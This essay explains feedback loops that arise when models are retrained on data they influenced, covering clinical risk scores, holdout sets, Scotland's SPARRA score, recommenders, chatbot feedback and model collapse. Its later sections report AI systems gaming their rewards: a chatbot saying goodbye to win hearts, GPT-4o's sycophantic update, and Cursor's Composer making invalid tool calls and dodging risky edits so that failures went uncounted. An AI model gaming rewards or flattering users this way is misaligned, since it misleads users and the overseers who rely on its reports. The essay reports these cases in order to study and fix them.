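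A successful warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have a complication without treatment. Treatment prevents it in 20 of them, so the records show 20 patients with complications and 80 without. The records don't distinguish the 20 patients who avoided a complication because of the warning from the 60 who were never going to have one. Monitoring would show the share of correct warnings falling from 40% to 20%, although the warnings had worked as intended. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), a review, describes the same effect in intensive care, where successful treatment makes the model appear wrong.

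If doctors respond more gradually than in this example, retraining can settle on the wrong value. Suppose the share of patients they treat is twice the predicted risk, so that a prediction of 40% leads them to treat 80%. Retraining then settles at about 29%. The prediction matches the records, but 43% of the group go without a treatment that would halve their risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. The score settles at around 30%, which leads to milder treatment than the untreated risk calls for.

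Liley, Emerson and colleagues analysed the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). If doctors act on a risk score and analysts then fit a new score to the resulting records, the new score underestimates the risk of the patients whom the old score helped. They call this way of refitting *naive updating*. Paradoxically, a better model can lead to a worse successor because, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain, a more accurate score prevents more harm at first and so moves the records further from the risk that the next score should estimate.

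### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated the problem with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. To simulate the models' influence on these real patients, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival whenever they assumed that a correct warning had saved someone.

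*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, describes the retraining test in more detail. The researchers divided the records into ten equal periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, applied it to the next period with some outcomes changed, and retrained it.

A model's *sensitivity* is the share of patients who die that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of survivors that it leaves unflagged. Every model's threshold was set to give 90% sensitivity, so a worse model has to flag more survivors to catch the same share of deaths. After one retraining, the mortality model's specificity fell by between 9% and 39%. These appear to be relative losses, since the earlier version gives a fall from 0.44 to 0.27 as 38.6%. For every 100 survivors, that fall would raise false alarms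 from 56 to 73.

That drop occurred even though only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. But it comes from a single retraining, and performance varied widely from one period to the next, so the average over all periods is more reliable. That average fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and to 0.41 when half did. Most of the loss came in the first one or two rounds.

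In the simulation, some patients also died of neglect after the model had classed them as safe, at a rate of 1%. Prevented deaths may therefore not explain the whole loss, though Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also damaged models when there was little or no neglect.

Using one model also degraded another. In a second test, a hospital used a model for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later built a mortality model from its records. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 came within 72 hours after a kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented an injury, 185 of those 404 deaths disappeared from the records, and the new mortality model had about 15% lower specificity. At the lowest rate of successful warnings, the loss was 8%. One team's model can therefore distort the data another team trains on, even if the second team's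 own model has never been in use.

In a third test, both models ran at once. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which could make the other model's prediction out of date. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, counting only predictions that were correct and still valid. The loss was small when doctors acted on few predictions. When they acted on 10% of correct warnings, 118 kidney predictions became invalid, compared with 5,841 at 75%. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment, but this may require new tests and cost a lot.

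The study covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. Hospitals also rarely know in advance how many warnings doctors will follow or how many will save a patient, as Vaid and colleagues acknowledge. Their percentages show that retraining a model after even modest use could cause harm, but hospitals should not use them to forecast their own losses.

### When doctors trust a mistaken prognosis

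Errors can build up in the opposite direction when predictions are self-fulfilling, as with the mortality score described by Fybish and Susnjak. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a score using 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that if a doctor trusted a false prediction of death, the patient received palliative care instead of treatment and died. The next model learned from that death as if the prediction had been right.

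The first model wrongly flagged about 20% of survivors. When doctors trusted every prediction, this false-positive rate kept rising as the model was updated. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated eventually outperformed one updated every year, although yearly updates gave the better model when there was no feedback. In one test, AUROC stayed level while false positives rose, so AUROC did not reveal the problem, just as it had not for the emergency department's bed forecasts.

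When Adam and colleagues had the doctors follow only 50% to 90% of the false predictions, false positives rose more slowly than under full trust. They also simulated doctors who became more sceptical as the model's false-positive rate went up. This helped with one kind of model but not with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It failed there because the simulated doctors judged the model on its original training data, where the random forest's false-positive rate fell, so they trusted it more while retraining continued to damage it.

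These assumptions are extreme, and Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 would die anyway and the first model would wrongly flag 180 others. If doctors trusted every prediction, deaths would nearly triple to 280, which any hospital would notice. A weaker effect could be much harder to detect.

Retraining on only the latest year was among the worst ways to update the model, because that year's data contained a high proportion of deaths the model had caused. Using all the records, including those from before deployment, slowed the damage. Giving recent data more weight, as is usually advised for outside drift, can help a hospital when the world is changing but could make this kind of feedback worse.

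Adam and colleagues also tried removing suspect records before each update. Dropping every patient the model had flagged came closest to the ideal of removing only the false deaths. Randomly dropping deaths until the count matched the expected number did nearly as well. In the opening example, though, dropping flagged patients would leave no new records for the group with a 40% risk, so the model would keep predicting 40% even if their real risk had changed.

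### Recording and modelling treatment

Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when models are used to keep predictive modelling viable. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges hospitals to start tracking the affected patients promptly. A useful record would include the model version, the score, when the doctor saw it, the treatment planned before then, and the treatment given afterwards. Listing only the treatments is not enough, because a surgeon who operates on a high-scoring patient might have operated anyway. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably say how much of a complex decision was due to the score.

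Good records alone don't correct the data. Vaid and colleagues tried dropping patients whose care the model had influenced and, separately, adding an input that marked them. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored the retrained model's specificity. Dropping patients leaves fewer deaths to learn from, and the models relied too heavily on the extra input.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses a related method, *prediction conditioning*, which gives the new model the earlier prediction as an input. In the opening example, a model trained on records from several cycles could learn that 20% of patients have complications after a high prediction and 40% after a low one. Doctors would need to see the 40%, because the 20% already includes the effect of treatment. In the paper's demonstrations, results depend heavily on the rule for turning predictions into decisions, and changing the rule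 can make the same model push outcomes in a different direction.

A more direct approach is to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, as Feng and colleagues do to monitor models. Like reject inference in lending, this works only if the records contain whatever guided the original decisions. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but 50 are severe cases with a 60% risk of complications if untreated, and 50 are mild cases with a 20% risk. Doctors can tell them apart at the bedside and treat only the severe cases, halving their risk to 30%. Complications then occur in 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, so the treatment looks harmful in the records.

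A hospital can't simply retrain on flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat, because those patients were probably healthier than their scores suggested. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using them as a ready-made comparison group.

If a randomised trial has measured the effect of treatment, the hospital can use the result to estimate the untreated risk. In the opening example, 20% of treated patients have complications and treatment halves the risk, so the untreated risk is 40%. This doesn't require withholding treatment from anyone, but any error in the assumed effect makes the estimate wrong too. If treatment in this hospital cut the risk by only a quarter, 30% of treated patients would have complications, and the same calculation would give an untreated risk of 60% instead of 40%.

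A hospital could also set rules in advance for what doctors must do at each score, which would make the model's influence easier to calculate. But doctors would lose some discretion, and in the UK the model would become subject to medical-device rules.

### Keeping some patients outside the model

A *holdout set* avoids the need to reconstruct what would have happened if doctors hadn't seen the score. The hospital randomly chooses some patients, hides their scores from their doctors, and trains the next model only on those patients. They get ordinary care and can have the same treatments as anyone else.

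A holdout measures risk under ordinary care, which can be lower than the risk without treatment. If doctors would treat half of the example group without seeing a score, 30% of the holdout patients would have complications. If they would treat the whole group, 20% would. A model trained on those patients would class them as low-risk, and doctors who relied on it might stop treating them. Adam and colleagues cite a model that learned that asthma lowered the risk of death from pneumonia, an error usually explained by the extra care hospitals gave patients with asthma. People who use a score need to know that a low value can mean "low risk with the usual treatment".

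Choosing the size of a holdout involves a trade-off. Each extra patient in it loses the benefit of the score but makes the next model a little more accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the total number of patients, n is the number in the holdout, and k₁ is the average cost of caring for a patient without the score. k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on n patients, which falls as n grows. Costs can be counted in complications, deaths or money. If each extra patient improves the score by less than the one before, and care with a good enough score costs less than care without one, there is a best holdout size between 0 and N.

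In the opening example, if doctors would not treat these patients without a warning, withholding the score from 100 of them leads to 20 extra complications per cycle (40 instead of 20). A smaller holdout directly harms fewer people, but its risk estimate is more likely to fall below 30% by chance, and doctors would then stop treating everyone in the group. The table assumes 1,000 such patients per cycle and compares each holdout with treating them all.

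| Holdout size | Extra complications in the holdout | Chance of wrongly stopping treatment | Expected extra complications from that mistake | Total extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 15% | 30 | 35 |
| 50 | 10 | 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.5% | 3 | 23 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.2% | Less than 1 | 40 |

Naive updating would cause an average of 100 extra complications per cycle, more than even a poorly sized holdout would. But if the untreated risk never changed, the hospital could keep its first model and cause no extra complications, so a holdout is worthwhile only if the hospital needs to update its model.

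Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their formula to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. They imagined a health service with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, after which it would refit the score. The best holdout size was 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6%, by one method and 13,313 by another. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was 8,172 with the first and 8,164 with the second, so the exact size hardly mattered near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because harm can rise much faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large.

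The pre-eclampsia figures are only illustrative. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score would improve with more patients. Their formula also treats aspirin as preventing 63% of cases among the women who take it, but their description of the evidence implies 37%.

In larger populations, the best holdout is a smaller share of patients. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of the holdout, the best size grows with the square root of the total number of patients. A health service with four times as many patients needs a holdout only twice as large, while a small hospital may have to withhold the score from a large share of its patients.

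Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also proved that, in large populations whose risks keep drifting, the extra harm compared with using a perfect score grows at least in proportion to the population size, N, under naive updating or no updating. With a well-sized holdout and more frequent updates as N grows, the extra harm grows only in proportion to N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times larger has about 100 times the extra harm. The proof assumes that risks change gradually and that harm depends on how far the score is from the true risk under ordinary care.

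Doctors may also learn from the score and apply what they have learned to holdout patients. The holdout would then no longer show what happens without the model. A health service can reduce this problem by withholding the score from whole hospitals or from all the patients of certain doctors.

### Is it acceptable to withhold a score?

One objection to a holdout is that doctors should use the best information they have for every patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that a random holdout may violate a doctor's duty to an individual patient, but argue that it can still be right for patients as a whole, because updating the model without one could make scores less accurate for everyone. High-risk patients whose scores are too low may then miss treatment they need.

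This reply is persuasive only if the hospital has no good alternative. In the opening example, the hospital already knows that the patients are at high risk and that treatment halves that risk. It could keep the old model or estimate the untreated risk from trial evidence, so it would struggle to justify 20 avoidable complications. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings a hospital cannot withhold a score from even one patient and must put up with a less accurate model. They consider holdouts easier to defend for problems such as tooth decay, where ordinary care often works well and a missed warning does little harm.

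Consent doesn't fully solve the problem. Chislett and colleagues note that UK hospitals don't necessarily need a patient's consent to train a model on health records, and don't need it to use a model in care. Consent may be ethically necessary for withholding a score, though, because the patient may lose something for the benefit of others. But volunteers are likely to differ from other patients, and a model trained only on them may work worse for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues add that even volunteers shouldn't face a serious risk of harm.

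| How to choose the holdout | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients | Represents the whole population | Patients have not agreed to go without the score |
| Random hospitals or areas | Everyone in the same place gets the same standard of care | Care depends on where people live, and the places may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Respects patients' choices | Probably unrepresentative, and may be too few |

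A hospital could limit the harm by drawing a new holdout for each update, so the same people don't go without the score every time. It could also restrict the holdout to patients with scores near the treatment threshold, where doctors may be unsure what is best, but this would provide little information about patients at much higher risk.

### What live hospital data show

Warnings from models used in hospitals may already be changing the outcomes that future models will learn from. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the model was introduced. That figure comes from comparing the 705 days before the change with the 145 days after it, so other changes in the hospital could explain some or all of the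 improvement. If the warnings did save lives, a model retrained on the hospital's records could underestimate the risk of similar patients.

Monitoring alone may not reveal why outcomes differ from a model's predictions. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined a readmission model in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no clear trend for two and a half years, then may have started to fall. They point out that this could mean either that care had improved or that the model's predictions had become too high. If the scores had prompted the better care, retraining could undo the improvement.

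Neither study tested what happens when a hospital retrains its model on the affected records. The evidence of damage from retraining still comes from theory and simulations. The size of the problem also depends on whether models change care at all, and according to the 2025 intensive-care review, few have improved patient outcomes.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland has faced this problem nationwide with SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission), a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of residents, and family doctors can use it to plan extra care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues built version 4 from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*,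 2024).

Doctors could see version 3's scores throughout that period. If a high score led a doctor to prevent an admission, version 4 learned from the lower risk that followed. Replacing version 3 with version 4 could therefore take extra care away from the people who had benefited from it. The developers could not measure the size of this effect because version 3 was too widely available for them to observe the health service without it.

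Version 4 predicted admissions better than version 3, and was better calibrated when the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points. But the test records also came from patients whose doctors could see version 3's score. Version 4 might have done better partly because it had learned what happens after doctors act on that score, which would not make it better at showing them which patients to help.

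Ideally, doctors would act on version 3 first and then on version 4, which estimates the risk that remains. The developers considered this impractical and proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. In the opening example, version 3 would give 40%, version 4 would give 20%, and the doctor would see 40% and continue treatment. In tests, this rule slightly reduced accuracy and calibration, which the developers accepted to avoid underestimating people's risk.

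The rule overstates a patient's risk if that risk really falls. If a new drug cut the untreated risk from 40% to 25%, version 3 would still give 40%, and the doctor would see the higher figure. Applying the rule to versions 5 and 6 would retain every earlier overestimate. The rule is a reasonable precaution for one replacement but a poor basis for automatic retraining. Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated page from the developers, says that version 4 will soon replace version 3 and does not mention the higher-score rule.

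The developers also found that SPARRA may not need frequent retraining. They trained a model on data up to May 2014 and tested it at five dates from May 2015 to May 2017, and its performance didn't significantly decline. Scores that were never recalculated did become less accurate, because people's health changed. Public Health Scotland therefore plans to recalculate version 4 scores every month from new patient records while leaving the model unchanged, as it did with version 3. This keeps predictions up to date without training the model on outcomes it has influenced.

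## Retraining on users' reactions and on the model's own output

SPARRA's developers found that they could leave their model unchanged for years. A video platform can't, because new videos arrive all the time and its model has to predict who might like them. The model learns from clicks and viewing times, which exist only for the videos it selected.

Suppose two videos are equally good, and 10% of viewers click whichever one the platform puts first, while 6% click the one below. The platform happens to put video A above video B and shows the pair to 1,000 people. A gets 100 clicks and B gets 60, so a model that ignores position rates A higher and keeps it on top. The next 1,000 viewers produce the same numbers, and the platform won't discover the mistake unless it sometimes swaps the two.

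A model that counts clicks without dividing by the number of times each video was shown favours the videos it has shown most, like the urn model of policing. Even with that correction, if 10% of viewers would click a new video, there is a 35% chance that none of the first ten do. The model may then stop showing it, just as the lender stopped lending to people with short credit histories.

Users' tastes are even harder to separate from the effects of recommendations. Someone who sees mostly football videos will click mostly on football. The records don't show whether that person would have preferred cookery, or whether seeing so much football has made them like football more.

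### Two early simulations

Two early simulations studied these possibilities separately. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user chose one item, based on a rough idea of how much they would like it and on how high the recommender had ranked it. Some recommenders trained once, while others retrained at every step on all the choices so far.

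Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike without making the users better off. Users who benefited least from their choices tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most. Some similarity is harmless, because people like many of the same things. But *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a simulation tool that reproduces the study, notes that choices became more alike than they would have if recommendations had matched everyone's real tastes.

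In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modeled users whose interest in an item rises slightly when they click on it and falls when they ignore it. They proved that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that keeps reappearing eventually goes to an extreme. The recommender affects only how fast this happens. Better predictions made the problem worse in their simulation, where interest moved to extremes fastest under recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user and slowest under one that chose at random.

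Adding randomness usually slowed the process, but it could also speed it up by revealing which items would hold the user's interest most strongly. A steady supply of new items worked better, because the system then never had to show any one item indefinitely. The simulated users never got bored and their interest could grow without limit, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't usually know how real interests change. Their study therefore can't show whether, or how quickly, a real platform narrows people's tastes.

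### Live tests of showing uncertain items

*Exploration* means showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. As with a lender's random approvals, the downside is immediate, while the benefit arrives later and goes partly to other users. This makes the benefit hard to measure with an ordinary *A/B test*, where a company randomly gives users different versions of a system. Both groups choose from the same videos, so if one group's clicks reveal a good new video, the other group gets it too.

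In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) got around this by splitting the videos as well as the users on a short-video platform with billions of users. For example, one group with 5% of the users might see only 5% of the videos, while a second group of the same size saw only a different 5%. The platform reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos in one group and filled every slot as usual in the other.

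They then counted how many videos succeeded without help, ignoring any reactions a video had received while it still qualified for a reserved slot. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the high thresholds they checked, from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions. The ordinary recommender had therefore been missing many videos that people would like. Creators in the exploration group also responded by making more videos that found an audience, which accounted for part of the growing gap between the groups.

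That experiment didn't show that viewers were better off. A second test hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time and with the share of videos hidden. Su and colleagues infer that exploration benefits users by enlarging the stock of videos they can discover. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the test removed videos, and adding them may have a smaller effect. Su and colleagues also note that the benefit could level off.

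A third test compared users directly. For six weeks, the platform ranked videos for some users by a score drawn at random from the range it considered plausible for each video, instead of by its best estimate. Videos with uncertain scores therefore sometimes ranked high. Positive reactions to new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied users rose steadily. That number depends on a model that predicts how people would answer a survey, so any errors in the model affect it.

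Other live tests suggest that platforms can increase variety without losing much engagement. In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), a platform gave fresh content its own slot for a month. Creators uploaded more, with only a minor effect on short-term engagement. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a test on an app that suggests conversation starters. Clicks provide information only about what the model suggested, so the developers also used questions that people had typed themselves. The app then showed 30.65% more distinct suggestions, and people used it on 0.04% more days.

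### A bedtime reminder that kept people awake

Exploration can also happen by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed.

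Users in the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the control group, and the difference was still 3.6% eight weeks after the campaign. Their feeds also shifted towards videos about games, anime and sport, which are popular with people who like celebrity content, and away from videos about books, farming and cars. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing many people too little of this material. Users' responses to the reminders showed that they liked it, and the recommender showed them more of it after retraining on those responses.

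They infer this from the mix of videos in the feeds, not from the model itself. The effect is surprisingly large, so its direction is more believable than its size. The boost raised the share of users who received a reminder by only 16 percentage points. If the reminders caused the whole increase, one video of under 30 seconds would have nearly doubled night-time use among the people who received it because of the boost.

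The effects of a campaign like this on the training data are likely to continue after it ends. The experiment also shows that exploration improves a recommender at whatever objective it is already trained for. Here, exploration turned up more of what kept people watching, which was the opposite of what the campaign was for.

### Teaching chatbots to win approval

Chatbots can learn from users' reactions too. Developers usually train a *reward model* to predict which replies people will like, then use *reinforcement learning* to make the chatbot more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

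In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used as a training signal the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. Their reward model looked like a good guide at first. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to win hearts. They then trained three new versions that gave different weights to hearts, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users.

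| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often put a heart on the last message of a conversation, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model could predict hearts well without measuring whether a reply was good. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

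### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar signal contributed to a well-known failure at OpenAI. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

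Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

The update generally scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results from users. Those results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update, so they could show that the model pleased users but not that it had improved.

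By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

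In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that always agrees with them. Restoring the old model doesn't remove the ratings that people gave the sycophantic one. Any team that rolls back a model should exclude ratings of the withdrawn version from later training, or at least label them.

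### New versions every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains on users' reactions several times a day. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 points if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if they reject it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

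0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training favours making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to ignore. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

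Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on a set of coding tests. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. AI Beat discussed the account in *the agent learns to dodge* (March 2026).

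Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. One involved tool calls, which it often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. This is a form of selective labels, in which the model influenced which of its failures entered the data. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

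The other trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because the reward didn't penalise code that Composer never wrote. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with when real users are involved, and that each attempt becomes a useful bug report. This is convincing when the gaming annoys people, and programmers notice when they don't get the code they asked for. The argument doesn't apply when the gaming pleases people, as ChatGPT's flattery did. Whether an edit survives in someone's code is a better signal than an instant rating, because it depends at least partly on whether the code works.

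Another option is to train directly on users' reactions, without a reward model to predict them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods in live tests of a video recommender. Direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, and the reward model raised it by 0.537%. The developers also considered the reward model easier to game. Using direct feedback removes errors in predicting what people will watch, but watch time may still be a poor measure of quality.

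### When models learn from generated text

Models can also affect later training data by writing some of it. Text on the web increasingly comes from language models, and developers collect web text to train new ones. The loss of quality or variety that can result is called *model collapse*. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who described two stages. In the early stage, models lose rare material, and in the late stage, their output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

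Chance alone can remove rare material. Suppose an expression appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and the next model learns only from 1,000 documents that the current model generated. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression, and in that case no later model can learn it.

Chance errors also build up in common material. Suppose a model only has to learn the average length of human-written reviews, and each version produces as many new reviews as the original human dataset contained. The table gives the expected squared error of later versions, with the first version's error set to 1.

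| What each new version learns from | 10th version | 100th version |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous version's reviews | 10 | 100 |
| Half new human reviews, half the previous version's | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| The original human reviews and all generated ones so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In the first row, each round adds as much chance error as the original sample had, and nothing removes it. Larger samples slow this down, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) concludes that escaping collapse requires keeping some real data. In the last row, the tenth batch is a tenth of the pool, so its chance error adds a hundredth as much to the squared error as the first batch's did. The contributions add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first batch's squared error.

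*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs when real and generated data accumulate in this way, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to a wider range of models. The original data need to stay in the pool, but their share of it can fall. By the 100th version in the example, only 1% of the pool is human-written, and *Position* (2025) stresses that collapse is avoidable even if the human share shrinks towards zero.

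*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this by proving that mixing real and generated data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the generated share becomes vanishingly small. But it assumes that generated data differ systematically from real data, and it compares the resulting model with one trained on the same amount of real data alone. For example, if 1% of the reviews are generated and are 100 words too long, the estimated average length will be one word too high no matter how many reviews the developers collect.

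The results therefore concern different questions. Discarding human data can make errors grow with each round. Keeping it can stop that growth, but the model may still be worse than one trained only on human data. In the table, every later version is worse than the first, because generated reviews contain no new information about how long human reviews are.

Hardt asks when retraining will correct a model's initial errors. He assumes unlimited data in each round and a perfect fit, which removes the chance errors in the table. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on its own output does not change and keeps its errors. If some of the data in each round are new and human-made, each round multiplies the remaining error by the share of the data that the model generated.

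The error can still disappear if the human share shrinks, provided that the sum of the shares grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the error, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of the original error permanently.

For a pool that keeps everything, the relevant share is each round's new human data divided by the whole pool. A constant supply of human data will eventually remove the original error if the supply of generated data is also constant, though convergence can be very slow, as in Hardt's earlier example. It isn't enough if generated text grows too fast. If a pool of 100 documents doubles every round and only ten of the new documents are human-written each time, about 90% of the original error will remain permanently. The analysis also assumes that human language doesn't change.

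### When models label their own training data

Even if people create all the photos or documents, a model may supply the labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of software that tags photos online. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. The most accurate rule is to tag every woman as a nurse. If half of all new tags come from this model and half from people, the share of women tagged as nurses will rise from 67% towards 83%. A model that tagged a random two-thirds as nurses would make more mistakes but leave the share unchanged.

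Taori and Hashimoto measure how far a model's outputs exaggerate or understate a pattern in its training data, and call the largest such gap δ. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. They prove that the bias can never move further from its level in the human data than:

δ × (m + k) / m

The formula holds because, in the long run, the bias in the data is the model's bias multiplied by the model-labelled share, k / (m + k), and the model then adds up to δ more. The model's bias can therefore reach 2δ if people label half the new examples, and 5δ if they label a fifth. The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

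They tested this by repeatedly retraining real models on existing datasets with simulated feedback. In one test, half the pictures showed dogs, and the share the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels. The model also became more accurate as the dataset grew, so someone checking only accuracy would have seen reason to continue retraining.

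A second test used photos of activities such as cooking, in which 70% of the people were female. The first model labelled 90% as female, so δ was about 20 points. When the model supplied 80% of new labels, the bias could reach its maximum under the formula, and after 16 rounds the model labelled 97% as female. Even when people supplied half the labels, the model labelled 95% as female. In activities where most of the people were male, the bias grew towards male labels.

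For text, the result depended on how the model chose its words. *Beam search*, which looks for the most probable sentence, increased the average number of quotation marks in each output from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula predicted. Randomly choosing among the likelier words, in proportion to their probability, increased it only from 0.4 to 0.6. Taori and Hashimoto also stabilised beam search by overfitting the model to its training data, but the text became less coherent and the model repeated more memorised text.

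Before any feedback begins, builders can use the formula to estimate how much worse the bias could get, by comparing the first model's outputs with its training data. But this estimate may be too low, as it was for beam search. Taori and Hashimoto also assume that every model label goes back into the data. In practice, people correct some labels and post only the outputs they like.

### What to build in from the start

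The most important data to protect are those people made without the model's help. A builder should keep the original human data permanently, add new human data in every round and record where each item came from. Labeling an output as generated when the model produces it is much easier than identifying it years later. Systems like Cursor's can't simply mix in old reactions, because their training method needs data from the current version of the model, but they can still keep human-written tasks and answers for testing.

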